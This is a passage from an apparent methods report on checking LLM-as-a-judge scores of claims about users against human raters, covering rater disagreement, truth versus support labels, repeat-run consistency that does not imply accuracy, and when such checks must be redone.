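Some claims have more than one reasonable rating. Two people may agree on everything in a set of emails and still disagree on whether two occasions make a habit. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) calls such rating tasks indeterminate and shows that they can distort comparisons between models and people. The experts on the breast cancer papers differed similarly, for example on whether a sample was large enough. Most of their disagreements about the criteria for cancer-causing microbes came from different interpretations, and only four of 336 answers involved directly opposed conclusions.

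A majority label hides disagreement among raters. If three of five raters call a claim supported, the majority label is 1, and a model that scores the claim 1.0 appears perfect. Against the five individual ratings, a score of 1.0 has a Brier score of 0.40, while a score of 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.24, which is better because lower is more accurate. Keeping the individual ratings therefore rewards a model for reflecting real disagreement. Researchers could also let raters mark every grade they find defensible, and count the model as wrong only if it chooses a grade that nobody marked.

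But disagreement can also come from carelessness, as with the overlooked passages in the citation study. Asking raters to mark the text behind their rating helps separate careless disagreement from legitimate disagreement. If someone changes a rating after seeing a passage they had missed, the first rating was a mistake, but if both raters have read the same passage and still disagree, the disagreement is probably legitimate.

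### Claims that only one person can judge

Only the user can say with much authority whether a claim such as "the user is unhappy with their job" is true, but other people can judge whether the observations support it. A good check would therefore get the truth label from the user and the support label from at least two other people.

The outsiders need to see the same observations as the model, and these may include private emails. Users could choose which records to share, or researchers could write records for invented people and control the evidence for each claim. Invented records protect privacy but may be tidier than a real inbox. Users could rate support themselves, but they would have to ignore what they know about their own lives. Even NIST's trained assessors seem to have found it hard to ignore background knowledge.

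Only the user can provide truth labels, so researchers can check them by asking the user again a few weeks later without showing the first answer. If the user often changes their mind about one type of claim, no score for those claims can match both answers. A changed answer may also mean that the user's life has changed, so the question should specify a date.

### Consistency without accuracy

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each with the same prompt. Llama 3 8B repeated its score exactly for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters, and were on average 23 and 10 points too high out of 100. The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement between them can't explain the result.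 Such close agreement between raters is unusual, though, and the models are old.

Reliability statistics that use only the model's verdicts can also fail to show how accurate those verdicts are. Zhu calculated a standard reliability statistic, KR-20, for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and got 0.522. The correct verdicts gave 0.523, so a judge that made no mistakes would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

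GPT-5 gave the same answer in 92.3% of repeated runs on two of the breast cancer papers. On several of the questions where its answers varied, it alternated between the experts' majority answer and the dissenting one, which suggests that varying answers can indicate that a claim is open to dispute. Repeating the same prompt measures only random variation, so researchers have to change the wording to find out whether it affects the scores, as Zhu recommends.

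### When a check expires

A check applies only to the scoring model, prompt and kind of claim it tested. If only the model or prompt changes, the human labels remain valid, because they describe how well the stored observations support the stored claims. Developers can score the same claims again and compare the results with the old labels with little effort. They also need to recalculate any recalibration curve, because a score of 0.8 may mean something different with the new model or prompt.

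If the model that writes the claims changes, people need to label a fresh sample. The new model may make fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, which the scoring model may be worse at catching. It may also write broader claims from the same emails. A fresh sample is also needed when the observations change, for example when a system tested on emails starts to use screenshots. In a system like GUM, one model writes both the claims and the scores, so replacing it means checking the old claims again and labelling new ones.

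If developers try twenty prompts and keep the one that best matches the human labels, part of its advantage will be luck. They should choose the prompt on one set of labels and test it on another. Recording the exact model version and prompt with every score lets them tell later which check against human raters applies to it. Some providers update a model without changing its name, but regularly rescoring a fixed set of claims can reveal such changes.
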